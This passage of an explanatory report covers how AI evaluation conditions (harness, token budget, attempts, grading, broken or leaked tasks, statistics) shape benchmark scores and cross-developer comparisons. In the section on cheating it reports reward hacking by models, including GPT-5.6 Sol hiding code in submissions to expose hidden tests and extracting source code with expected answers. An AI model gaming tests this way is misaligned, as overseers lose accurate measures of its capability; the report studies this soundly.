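The size of the effect is also uncertain. Nadgir and colleagues later repaired the benchmark, removing faulty tasks and shortcuts and adding ten new tasks. On the repaired version, Opus 4.5 scored 82% in CORE-Agent and 90% in Claude Code, which narrowed the gap from 36 points to eight. Some of the original gap may therefore have come from faulty tasks. The remaining gap can't be attributed to the harness alone, since Opus 4.5 used extended reasoning only in Claude Code.

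Other benchmarks have produced similar or larger gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. It also cites cases where changing only the harness shifted GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points, and a single model's score on SWE-bench Verified Mini by up to nearly 48 points. By comparison, papers often present gains of two to four points as meaningful progress.

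Harnesses also differ in how they handle long tasks, which can produce more text than a model can process at once. One method, compaction, retains task-relevant information as the record grows. In its simulated networks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction, so a harness without it would have understated the model's hacking ability.

A model doesn't always do better in its developer's own harness. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the developers' harnesses with METR's own, one of which, ReAct, is a very simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Claude Code didn't seem to beat METR's harnesses with Opus 4.5, and neither did Codex with GPT-5. Testers therefore can't correct for a difference in harness by adding a fixed number of points, and have to run the model in both.

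### The token budget

A cap on tokens limits the cost of a test, and raising it rarely made much difference for older models because they got stuck early. The UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how this changed with models released around November 2025. AISI and Irregular reran some of their private hacking tasks with much larger budgets. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In AISI's simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, as OpenAI notes in its advice to evaluators.

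AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. Going from 50 million to 100 million tokens therefore raises the success rate about as much as going from 10 million to 20 million, but uses five times as many extra tokens. At a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs still cost only about $10 each on average, and none cost as much as $60. At that average, a test with 100 tasks and ten attempts at each would cost about $10,000.

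Low token caps affect some models and tasks more than others. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a low cap can make a new model look closer to its predecessors than it is. Low caps also cut off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With 2.5 million tokens, the best recent models could complete hacking tasks about two hours long 80% of the time, and with 50 million they could complete tasks about 14 hours long at the same rate.

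Two equally capable models could fall on opposite sides of a capability threshold if they are tested with different token budgets. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. A developer that stopped at 2 million could report the model as safely below a threshold that testing at 50 million would show it had crossed.

Extra tokens don't help everywhere. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suspects that the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. But a plateau doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a cap on turns or a time limit can also cause one.

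The best token budget depends on the purpose of the test. To track progress over time, UK AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens and a simple harness, even though both understate what models can do. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon for them. To support a claim about a safety limit, testers should keep raising the budget until the score levels off or the money runs out. Irregular proposes tracking the cost per success as the budget rises. This cost usually falls at first, as more attempts succeed, then climbs once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. Testers who can't afford to go further can reasonably stop where the cost per success is lowest.

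### The number of attempts

A model that solves a task 20% of the time scores 20% if it gets one try. If it gets ten independent tries and any success counts, it scores about 89%, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

Both figures can be fair, depending on who is using the model. A single attempt is the right measure for a customer who wants a job done, or for an attacker who would be caught after one mistake. Allowing many attempts makes sense if the attacker can easily try again and can tell when an attempt has worked.

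In their 2025 hacking tests, OpenAI counted success within 12 attempts for GPT-5, while Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude Opus 4. A model that solved a challenge on 5% of its attempts would score about 46% under OpenAI's rule and 79% under Anthropic's. OpenAI's rule is also slightly unclear, because the company recorded the result of its 16 runs "over the best set of rollouts". If a model succeeded once in 16 runs, the usual formula would give it a 75% chance of success within 12, but it would score 100% if OpenAI picked the best 12 runs.

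Readers can't convert between single-attempt and multiple-attempt scores using a benchmark average alone. Suppose two models each average 20% with one attempt per task. The first has a 20% chance on every task, so its score rises to about 89% if it gets ten attempts and needs only one success. The second always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, so its score stays at 20% however many attempts it gets. To compare them, a reader needs the success rate for each task, or at least the scores for both one attempt and many.

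Some tests grade only the model's most common answer across several attempts. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, OpenAI reported results on some biology questions as consensus@32, meaning the model answered each question 32 times. This method rewards consistency, so a model that gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time would almost always fail, although it would almost certainly pass if any correct answer among the 32 counted.

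Developers also change their rules between models. By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting its Cybench score as the average success rate of single attempts, with 10 or 30 trials of each challenge, according to *Cybench*, another page of the notes on its system card. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89% under this rule. In 2025, Opus 4 had solved 22 of 39 challenges, or 56%, under an easier rule that required only one success in 30 attempts, so the improvement was probably larger than the difference between the two percentages. The set of challenges had also shrunk from 39 to 35.

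Thirty million tokens can be split across 30 short attempts or used on a single long one. Short attempts suit a task that a model might solve by stumbling on a shortcut, while a long attempt suits a task with many steps that build on each other. Two developers could therefore use the same number of tokens on a test and still favour different models by dividing them differently.

### The API or the consumer product

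Testing through the API gives testers more control than testing a consumer product. They can usually choose the exact version and settings, supply their own harness and repeat the test later. A consumer product adds the company's instructions, tools and filters, and the company can change any of them without notice. But most users only ever use the product, and some faults may appear only there.

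Even within one company's products, the same model can get very different results. MBABench 2.0 has 101 tasks in which an agent builds a financial model in a spreadsheet. GPT-6 Astra passed 15.8% of them in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT, according to results listed with Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed 7.9% in Claude Code. A reader could conclude that OpenAI's model was twice as good as Anthropic's or no better, depending on which OpenAI product they looked at.

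The API is usually the better choice for testing dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can build software around it. Testers need to check safeguards in both the API and the developer's own product, since some filters may run in only one of them. Testing only the API can make the product seem less protected than it is, and testing only the product can miss a weakness that would affect business customers who use the API.

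### A shared harness or a tailored one

The harness is the hardest of these choices to settle. A shared harness may put one model at a disadvantage, while results from harnesses tailored to each model also depend on the skill of whoever tailored them. Nadgir and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the repaired CORE-Bench in several harnesses, and the choice of harness made a large difference to the results.

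| Harness | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, shared | 100% | 51% |
| OpenCode, shared | 82% | 85% |
| The developer's own | 92% (Claude Code) | 95% (Codex) |

In CORE-Agent, Anthropic's model looks almost twice as good as GPT-5.4. In OpenCode, a coding agent that works with models from different companies, and in the developers' own harnesses, GPT-5.4 is ahead by a single task, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. The reasoning settings also varied between rows. Over half of the failures in CORE-Agent came from calculating the wrong quantity or using the wrong measure, but none of those in OpenCode did. There, the agents mostly ran out of time, couldn't install the software they needed or gave up. Testing the models only in CORE-Agent would have given a controlled comparison, but the result would have been misleading.

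Shared harnesses still have advantages. If the tasks, budget and software are the same, a difference in scores is easier to trace to the models, and a developer can't outscore others by assigning more engineers to the test. Outsiders can repeat the work, and evaluators can add new models to an old series of results, which is why METR retests models when it changes its software.

The argument for tailoring the harness to each model is that, outside a test, customers and attackers will use whichever harness works best. Developers also increasingly train their models alongside their own agents, and an unfamiliar harness can make a model fail for trivial reasons. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's models made tool errors in Anthropic's harness. OpenAI thinks building a harness for every task and system would be the ideal way to draw out a model's full ability, but considers it impractical.

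Tailoring the harness to each model favours the model that the testers know best. A developer may have spent months on a harness for its own model, while an outside tester may have only a few weeks with each. Testers can reduce this bias by setting the same limit on engineering time for every model, or by asking each developer to supply a harness before it sees the tasks, but neither remedy removes differences in the engineers' skill.

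Reporting both scores is the best option for most tests. The shared score shows how the models compare under one set of conditions, and the tailored score shows what each can do with more help. If both scores rank the models in the same order by a clear margin, the ranking probably doesn't depend on the harness. If the rankings differ, as they do for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, testers should report that they can't separate the model's effect from that of the software around it. The extra runs roughly double the computing cost, though building and debugging a second harness may cost more than running it. Safety decisions should still use the higher score.

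Fixing the test conditions helps only if developers disclose them. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's team complained in December 2025 that most published results don't include the harness. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers also elicit too little of their models' capability and share too little for outsiders to tell how much they have missed. OpenAI now asks outside evaluators to report most of these conditions, including the reasoning setting and the limits on turns and attempts. Developers could publish the same details about their own tests, usually without revealing any dangerous questions.

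## Scoring a test and deciding whether two scores differ

To score a model's answers, testers need a rule for marking each one, and they have to decide which tasks and which successes count. Anyone who compares the score with another developer's then has to work out whether the difference could be due to chance.

### Four ways to mark an answer

The simplest method is exact match, in which a program compares the model's answer with a stored one. It suits multiple-choice questions and maths problems whose answer is a single number. It costs little and anyone can repeat it, but a crude program may reject "1/2" because the stored answer is "0.5". Guessing also raises the score. On questions with four options, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 70%. The Virology Capabilities Test makes guessing much less effective by giving credit only when the model judges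 every statement in a question correctly, but this also means that one mistake loses all the credit for that question. A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time would get a question with five independent statements entirely right only 59% of the time.

Programming problems usually have many correct solutions, so testers run the model's code against hidden software tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes this method for one widely used set of problems. Each problem comes from a real bug that programmers have already fixed. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. Others check that the change hasn't broken anything that used to work. The model gets credit only if every test passes. The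 result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but the tests can require things that aren't in the description, or miss a mistake.

Experts can mark work that a program can't, such as the plans that Deloitte graded in Anthropic's bioweapons trial. They often use a rubric, a written list of what a good answer contains and how much each item is worth. Experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. An answer can also score well on a rubric by mentioning all the expected points, even if it wouldn't work in practice. Still, expert judgement can catch faults that programs miss. The non-profit METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when a program checked it.

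An automated grader is usually a language model that applies a rubric to thousands of answers. It may favour long or confident answers, or miss errors in subjects where it is weak, so the choice of grader can change the score. On MultiChallenge, a test of how well models follow instructions over a long conversation, the standard grader is GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports that GPT-4o frequently mis-scored answers, and that o3-mini was significantly more accurate on the samples OpenAI inspected. OpenAI switched to o3-mini and reported 69.6% for GPT-5. The switch probably made the scoring more accurate, but readers cannot fairly compare that figure with a competitor's score graded by GPT-4o.

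### Checking a grader against people

To check an automated grader, testers ask experts to mark a sample of the same answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. At least two experts should mark each answer, because a grader can't be expected to agree with experts more often than experts agree with each other. The sample also needs enough failures, and a random sample of a well-behaved model's answers may contain hardly any.

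The overall rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose experts accept 95 of 100 answers. A grader that passes everything agrees with them 95% of the time, yet catches none of the failures. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each passed answers at random at its own pass rate. For the grader that passes everything, observed and chance agreement are both 95%, so kappa is zero.

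It is more useful to report two rates separately: s, the share of real failures that the grader catches, and f, the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly fails. Testers can then correct the score:

true failure rate = (share of answers the grader fails − f) / (s − f)

If a grader fails 3% of a model's answers, catches 80% of real failures and wrongly fails 2% of acceptable answers, the true failure rate is about 1.3%, less than half the reported rate. Correcting for the grader's errors also adds uncertainty. If the 2% comes from four mistakes in 200 acceptable answers, its 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from close to zero to about 3%.

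A grader's error rate can also differ between models. Suppose a second model has the same true failure rate of 1.3%, but it writes in an unfamiliar style and the grader wrongly fails 4% of its acceptable answers. Its reported failure rate would be about 5%, so it would look considerably worse than the first model. Testers therefore need to check the grader again on each developer's models. OpenAI found grader errors when it ran its tests on Claude models in 2025.

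Any calculation meant to show that failures are rarer than some limit has to include the grader's error rates. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Feng and colleagues on calibrating an imperfect AI judge for this purpose.

### Broken tasks

Faulty tasks can make a test's scores wrong even when the grading is perfect. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by screening an older set of problems. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 of those 500, all of them problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems.

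In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem's tests relied on a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so many valid solutions failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't include. One description covered only one of the three bugs that the programmers' original change had fixed, but the tests checked all three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

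The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems that were hard for o3, just over a quarter of the set. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of all 500. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so further gains would have depended increasingly on meeting requirements that the descriptions left out.

OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead, a newer set with longer tasks. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that set too, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the set). Separately, five engineers reviewed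 each suspect task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number may be higher.

Some of these faults raise scores. Weak tests, for example, let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers most often chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks in the set, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%. The top score of 80.3% is also evidence that models were passing broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound ones and nothing else would score 70%, so at least ten points of the top score came from broken tasks. Weak tests, lucky guesses or memorised answers could explain those passes.

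In 74% of cases in the audit, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the kinds of fault that the automated reviewers had identified. The true agreement may be lower, since the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own view.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and didn't name a replacement. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its index of coding agents in mid-June 2026, The Decoder reported.

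Specialist evaluators also have to repair their own tests. METR (2026) removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and revised 53 in a January update. Most of these had confusing instructions, scoring errors or shortcuts that a model could easily exploit.

### Leaked answers

Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers appear in a model's training data, or when an agent can look them up during the test. SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable to this because its problems and their fixes come from public software projects that AI developers commonly use for training.

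OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these problems required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a detail from memory, that the setting had been added around version 4.1 of the software, and correctly predicted that the hidden tests would check for the setting.

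To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt OpenAI's own GPT-5.2-Chat and two other developers' models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about each problem. GPT-5 had access to the answers and 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. One AI judge rated how much each model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of some problems or their fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced details of a problem and its fix when given little more than the problem's ID number.

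This shows that contamination affects all three developers' models, but not how much it raised each model's score. A model that has memorized a fix can still be capable of working it out unaided. However, OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training. A model whose developer filters training data carefully could therefore score lower than an equally capable model from a less careful competitor.

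The usual way to keep test tasks out of training data is to keep them private. Test developers can also put public tasks behind a password, or add a distinctive string of text so that companies can find the tasks and remove them from training data. But outsiders can't check private tasks for errors as easily as volunteers and competitors can check public ones, so readers of a score on a private test have to trust whoever wrote the tasks.

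### Successes gained by cheating

A model can also pass a sound task by taking a shortcut (reward hacking). METR looks for this with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspect runs and decide whether to change the scores.

Scoring decisions can greatly change a model's time horizon, which here means the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, this fell to about 6 hours once METR removed the successes that came from reward hacking.

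GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to score. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
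|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range METR can measure reliably |

Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might be able to solve it honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied partly on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art.

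Comparing scores calculated under different rules can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.4's original score of 13 hours is higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3, so comparing them suggests that the newer model is worse. When both models are scored under the same rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is ahead, by 11.3 hours to about 6 if cheating is excluded and by more than 250 hours if cheating counts as success.

Even with a common rule, METR can penalise only the cheating it detects, so a model that conceals its cheating better would get a higher score. METR also thinks the prompts in the harness and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If time allows, testers can close the loophole the model used and run the task again, which gives the model a chance to solve it without cheating.

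### Which tasks count

The same number of correct answers gives a different percentage depending on how many tasks the testers include. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Two days earlier, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) had reported 74.5% for the model of the same name. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems because they didn't run reliably on its computers, while Anthropic used all 500, so GPT-5's slight apparent lead is based on scores from different sets of problems.

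OpenAI's score of 74.9% on 477 problems means GPT-5 solved about 357 of them. Its score on the full set would be about 71.5% if it failed all 23 missing problems and about 76.1% if it solved them all. Anthropic's 74.5% lies within that range, so the published figures don't show which model would score higher on the full set.

OpenAI disclosed the omission and listed the 23 problems, and Anthropic pointed out the difference in its notes. But a reader who saw only the headline figures would have missed the difference. Leaving out a few problems was also common. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* excludes 16 problems that don't run reliably on its computers, and notes that Anthropic used 489 problems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fair comparison would use only the problems that both testers ran.

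In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it had fixed the fault and would report on all 500 problems. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* gives GPT-5's new score as 72.8%, below Claude Opus 4.1's. If nothing else changed, GPT-5 solved about seven of the 23 problems that had been missing. Some of the drop could also be ordinary variation between runs.

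The two companies' methods differed in other ways. OpenAI told GPT-5 in a short prompt to check its solutions thoroughly. Anthropic gave its model only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Anthropic also tested its model with and without extended reasoning and reported the better result, which on this test was the one without it.

### Whether the difference could be luck

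A test's tasks are a sample of all the tasks testers might have chosen, so the difference between two scores depends partly on which tasks were in the test. A 95% confidence interval shows how large this effect might be. If testers repeated the comparison many times with new tasks, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true difference.

Take an invented example in which model A solves 24 of 39 tasks (61.5%) and model B solves 29 of 39 (74.4%). The difference is 12.8 percentage points. If each model had its own separate set of 39 tasks, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance variation, would be:

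SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tasks. The formula gives a standard error of 10.5 points. The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −8 to +33 points, so model B could be far better than model A or somewhat worse.

If both models attempt the same tasks, testers can look at each task separately. The invented results might break down like this:

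| | B solves it | B fails it |
|---|---|---|
| **A solves it** | 22 | 2 |
| **A fails it** | 7 | 8 |

The 30 tasks on which the models agree don't favour either one. The comparison depends on the other nine, which split seven to two. If b is the number of tasks that only B solves, c the number that only A solves, and n the total, the standard error for this paired comparison is:

SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

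This gives 7.4 points and an interval of about −2 to +27. The interval is narrower because hard tasks tend to be hard for both models, so much of the luck in choosing tasks cancels out, but it still includes zero. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would happen about 18% of the time.

With separate tasks for each model, the number of tasks needed for the interval just to exclude zero is:

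n = 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For success rates of 61.5% and 74.4%, the formula gives about 100 tasks per model. But if the true difference were 12.8 points, a test of that size would detect it only about half the time, because luck would make the measured difference smaller in about half of all tests. Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, so they replace 1.96 in the formula with 2.80, which raises the number to about 204 tasks per model. If both models attempt the same tasks and disagree as often as in the example, about 102 tasks are enough. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, does this kind of calculation and can account for the same tasks being hard for both models.

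Even 500 problems are too few to separate two closely matched models. The formula for separate tasks gives the 0.4-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. A paired comparison on all 500 problems would be more precise, with a margin of about 3.4 points if the models' results differed on 75 of them. That is still larger than both the original gap and the later 1.7-point gap in Anthropic's favour.

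Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their separate intervals overlap, especially if the models attempted the same tasks. Readers sometimes wrongly conclude from the overlap that there is no real difference. METR ran o3 on the same tasks in its old and new testing software and estimated time horizons of 94 minutes (95% interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes (39 to 150), respectively. The intervals largely overlap, but a paired test on the task scores showed that o3 did significantly better in the old software.

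*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that developers publish standard errors with their scores. For comparisons between models, it also recommends publishing the difference in score between each pair of models, the standard error of that difference and the correlation between their scores. Readers can then make a paired comparison without seeing the questions. If they have only the two averages, they have to use the wider interval.

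An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two models are equally good. The one in the example is compatible with a lead of 27 points. To claim that two models are equivalent, testers need to decide beforehand the largest difference that would be unimportant, such as three points, and then show that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses this method. It also compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference unless something is wrong with the test.

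### Repeated runs and many comparisons

Running each task several times gives a better estimate of how a model does on that task, but it isn't the same as adding more tasks. METR runs each task six times. Among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, six runs of one task would give about as much information about its average success rate as 1.4 runs on different tasks. Treating all six runs as independent would make the standard error about half what it should be.

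Errors of this size seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation methods are 40 to 60% too small. When tasks are run repeatedly, the simplest fix is to average each task's results first and calculate the standard error from those averages. Results from groups of related questions, such as several wordings of the same request, also need to be averaged within each group first.

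For a fixed budget, adding new tasks usually improves the precision of a single model's score more than repeating runs does. With GPT-5's pattern of results, even unlimited repeats would shrink the standard error by only about 18%, while doubling the number of tasks would shrink it by 29%. Repeats help more in paired comparisons, where much of the variation between tasks cancels out.

The more comparisons testers make, the more likely they are to find a difference that is due only to luck. Nine models form 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good and testers accepted a 5% risk of a false result for each pair, they would expect to find about two differences that weren't real. Holm's method, which *evalci* includes, guards against this. It starts with the p-value for each pair, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the two models were equally good. The smallest p-value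 has to be below 0.05/36, the next below 0.05/35, and so on until one fails. That comparison and all those with larger p-values count as inconclusive.

This correction works only if it covers every comparison the testers made, including unfavorable ones. Developers' announcements usually highlight the best results. OpenAI's GPT-5 launch post highlighted a telecoms customer service test on which GPT-5 scored 96.7% and o3 scored 58.2%, a gap far too large to be due to chance. But o3 did slightly better on the same benchmark's airline test, scoring 64.8% to GPT-5's 62.6%, according to the table at the end of the post.

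## Reading two developers' reports side by side

System cards from different developers often include tests with the same name, especially in biology. In 2025 OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 60% through its API and 71% in its consumer app. Grok 4's reported lead over o3 is therefore either 1 point or 12, depending on which xAI figure is used. When SecureBio tested both models on the same questions, their scores were one point apart.

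### A procedure for two system cards

A reader can avoid this kind of mistake by working through the following checks in order.

1. Find the tests that both developers ran, whatever they call them. SecureBio's virology test is "VMQA" in Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and "multimodal virology troubleshooting" in one part of OpenAI's GPT-5 card, according to a table by the Future of Life Institute.
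2. Check that the questions are the same. A developer may use an early version of a test, run only part of it, or leave out the questions with images.
3. Compare the answer format and the scoring rule.
4. Check which version of each model took the test, whether its safeguards were on, and how often it refused.
5. Compare the number of attempts, the reasoning settings and the tools.
6. Find the human baseline and the pass mark behind any verdict, such as "better than experts".
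7. Decide whether the two numbers can go in one table.

Refusals can greatly affect comparisons between models. In a later evaluation of an unreleased model, SecureBio noted that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of its other biology tests, and it corrected its comparison for this.

Developers' own comparison tables can hide differences in how many attempts each model was given. In its card for the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google listed two numbers for some competitors' scores. The higher number came from a majority vote over 64 answers for xAI's Grok models, and from a method that uses extra computing power to produce several answers and choose among them for Anthropic's models. These checks are also necessary when comparing two reports from the same company. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* warns that its performance results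 aren't directly comparable with those in earlier Gemini cards, because the company had added or updated benchmarks.

"Better than experts" can mean several things. On OpenAI's private set of questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, all the models in its GPT-5 comparison beat the 80th-percentile expert (63%), but none beat the experts' consensus answers (80%). On TroubleshootingBench, a newer set of 156 questions about laboratory mistakes, OpenAI's indicative threshold is the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts, 36.4%. Anthropic's pass mark for VCT was the average expert's score, so a model could pass a test under Anthropic's rule and fail it under OpenAI's.

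Two scores can go in the same table if the questions, format and scoring rule match, and any other differences have a small effect compared with the gap between the scores. A note can cover differences in settings, but usually not a difference in format, because its effect is too large.

Scores that can't be compared directly are still informative. A reader can compare each one with its own baseline, or follow one developer's models over time if the method stayed the same. Sometimes knowing which model the difference in methods favors is enough to compare the two. Suppose model A scores 55% when it has to pick every correct answer, and model B scores 50% on the same questions when it only has to pick one. Model A is probably ahead, since it scored higher on the harder version. The best comparison, where one exists, comes from an outside tester who ran both models.

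### Four reports on biology and chemistry

The table compares OpenAI's report on o3 (16 April 2025), Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 (22 May), Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (27 June) and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on 20 August. Most of the details about the first three come from Reed, McCaslin and Righetti's *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) and the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

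| | OpenAI, o3 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | xAI, Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT result | 59% | Above its pass mark, the experts' average | Shown in a chart | 60% (API), 71% (consumer app) |
| VCT questions | Early version | Includes images | Early version | Text-only, number not stated |
| VCT answer format | Pick one answer | Pick every correct answer | Pick one answer | Not stated |
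| Experts' VCT score | Given | Given | Omitted | 22.1%, from the full test |
| Confidence interval for VCT | Omitted | Omitted | Given | Omitted |
| Other public tests | ProtocolQA, rewritten so that the model writes its own answers | Four parts of LAB-Bench; matched or beat people on three | Three parts of LAB-Bench; WMDP biology and chemistry | WMDP biology 87% (API) and 88% (app), chemistry 83% and 85%; BioLP-Bench 47% and 44% |
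| Private tests | Long-form biorisk questions; tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 17 of 33 bioweapons questions; 0.83 and 0.72 on long virology tasks; others | Open-ended questions that experts assessed without scores | None listed |

VCT is the only test in all four reports, but o3's 59% and Grok 4's 60% fail the second and third checks. The full test has 322 questions, many with an image, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. xAI tested Grok 4 on only the text questions and doesn't state the answer format.

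In SecureBio's results in the GPT-5 card, leaving out the questions with images raised scores by about three to five points. GPT-5 scored 41.4% on the full test and 46.0% on the text-only part, and o3 scored 42.0% and 44.8%. The format seems to matter more than the choice of questions. In an earlier test that required every correct answer, SecureBio measured 44% for o3, 15 points below OpenAI's figure, although OpenAI's early version of the test also had slightly different questions.

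| Model | Developer's own VCT figure | SecureBio, text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59% | 44.8% |
| Grok 4 | 60% (API), 71% (app) | 45.8% |

The scores in the last column are comparable because one tester ran the same questions ten times on each model. The difference between the two scores is smaller than the amount each model's score typically varied between runs, so it doesn't justify ranking one model above the other.

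xAI's API figure is 14 points higher than SecureBio's, even though both used text-only questions. An easier answer format would explain a gap of that size, since it made a difference of about 15 points for o3. But xAI also removed its safeguards for these tests, and the two testers may have used different settings. Nor does xAI explain why the app beat the API by 11 points on VCT but was three points behind it on BioLP-Bench.

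xAI concludes that Grok 4 is "superhuman" at troubleshooting virology experiments, because both of its scores are far above the experts' 22.1%. The experts earned that score on the full test by picking every correct answer. SecureBio's lower figure for Grok 4 is still about twice what experts scored, so the model probably does beat them, though by less than xAI's numbers suggest. There is no published expert score for the text-only questions to settle the matter.

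Three of the reports include ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench about laboratory procedures. OpenAI's score can't be compared with Google's because OpenAI changed the test from multiple choice to written answers. WMDP is better suited to comparison because Google and xAI both ran its biology and chemistry questions, but xAI gives no confidence intervals and doesn't mention repeated runs.

The safest comparison for Google's results is with earlier Gemini models. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) again presents its VCT and LAB-Bench results in a chart. Gemini 3 Pro improved significantly over earlier Gemini models on LAB-Bench but not on VCT. Google shuffled the answer options and asked each question several times, which reduces the effect of luck, but the number of repeats varied between models because of limits in the test environment. Google ran its full set of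 weapons-related tests on "a similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro and only limited extra tests on the final version.

### The STREAM standard

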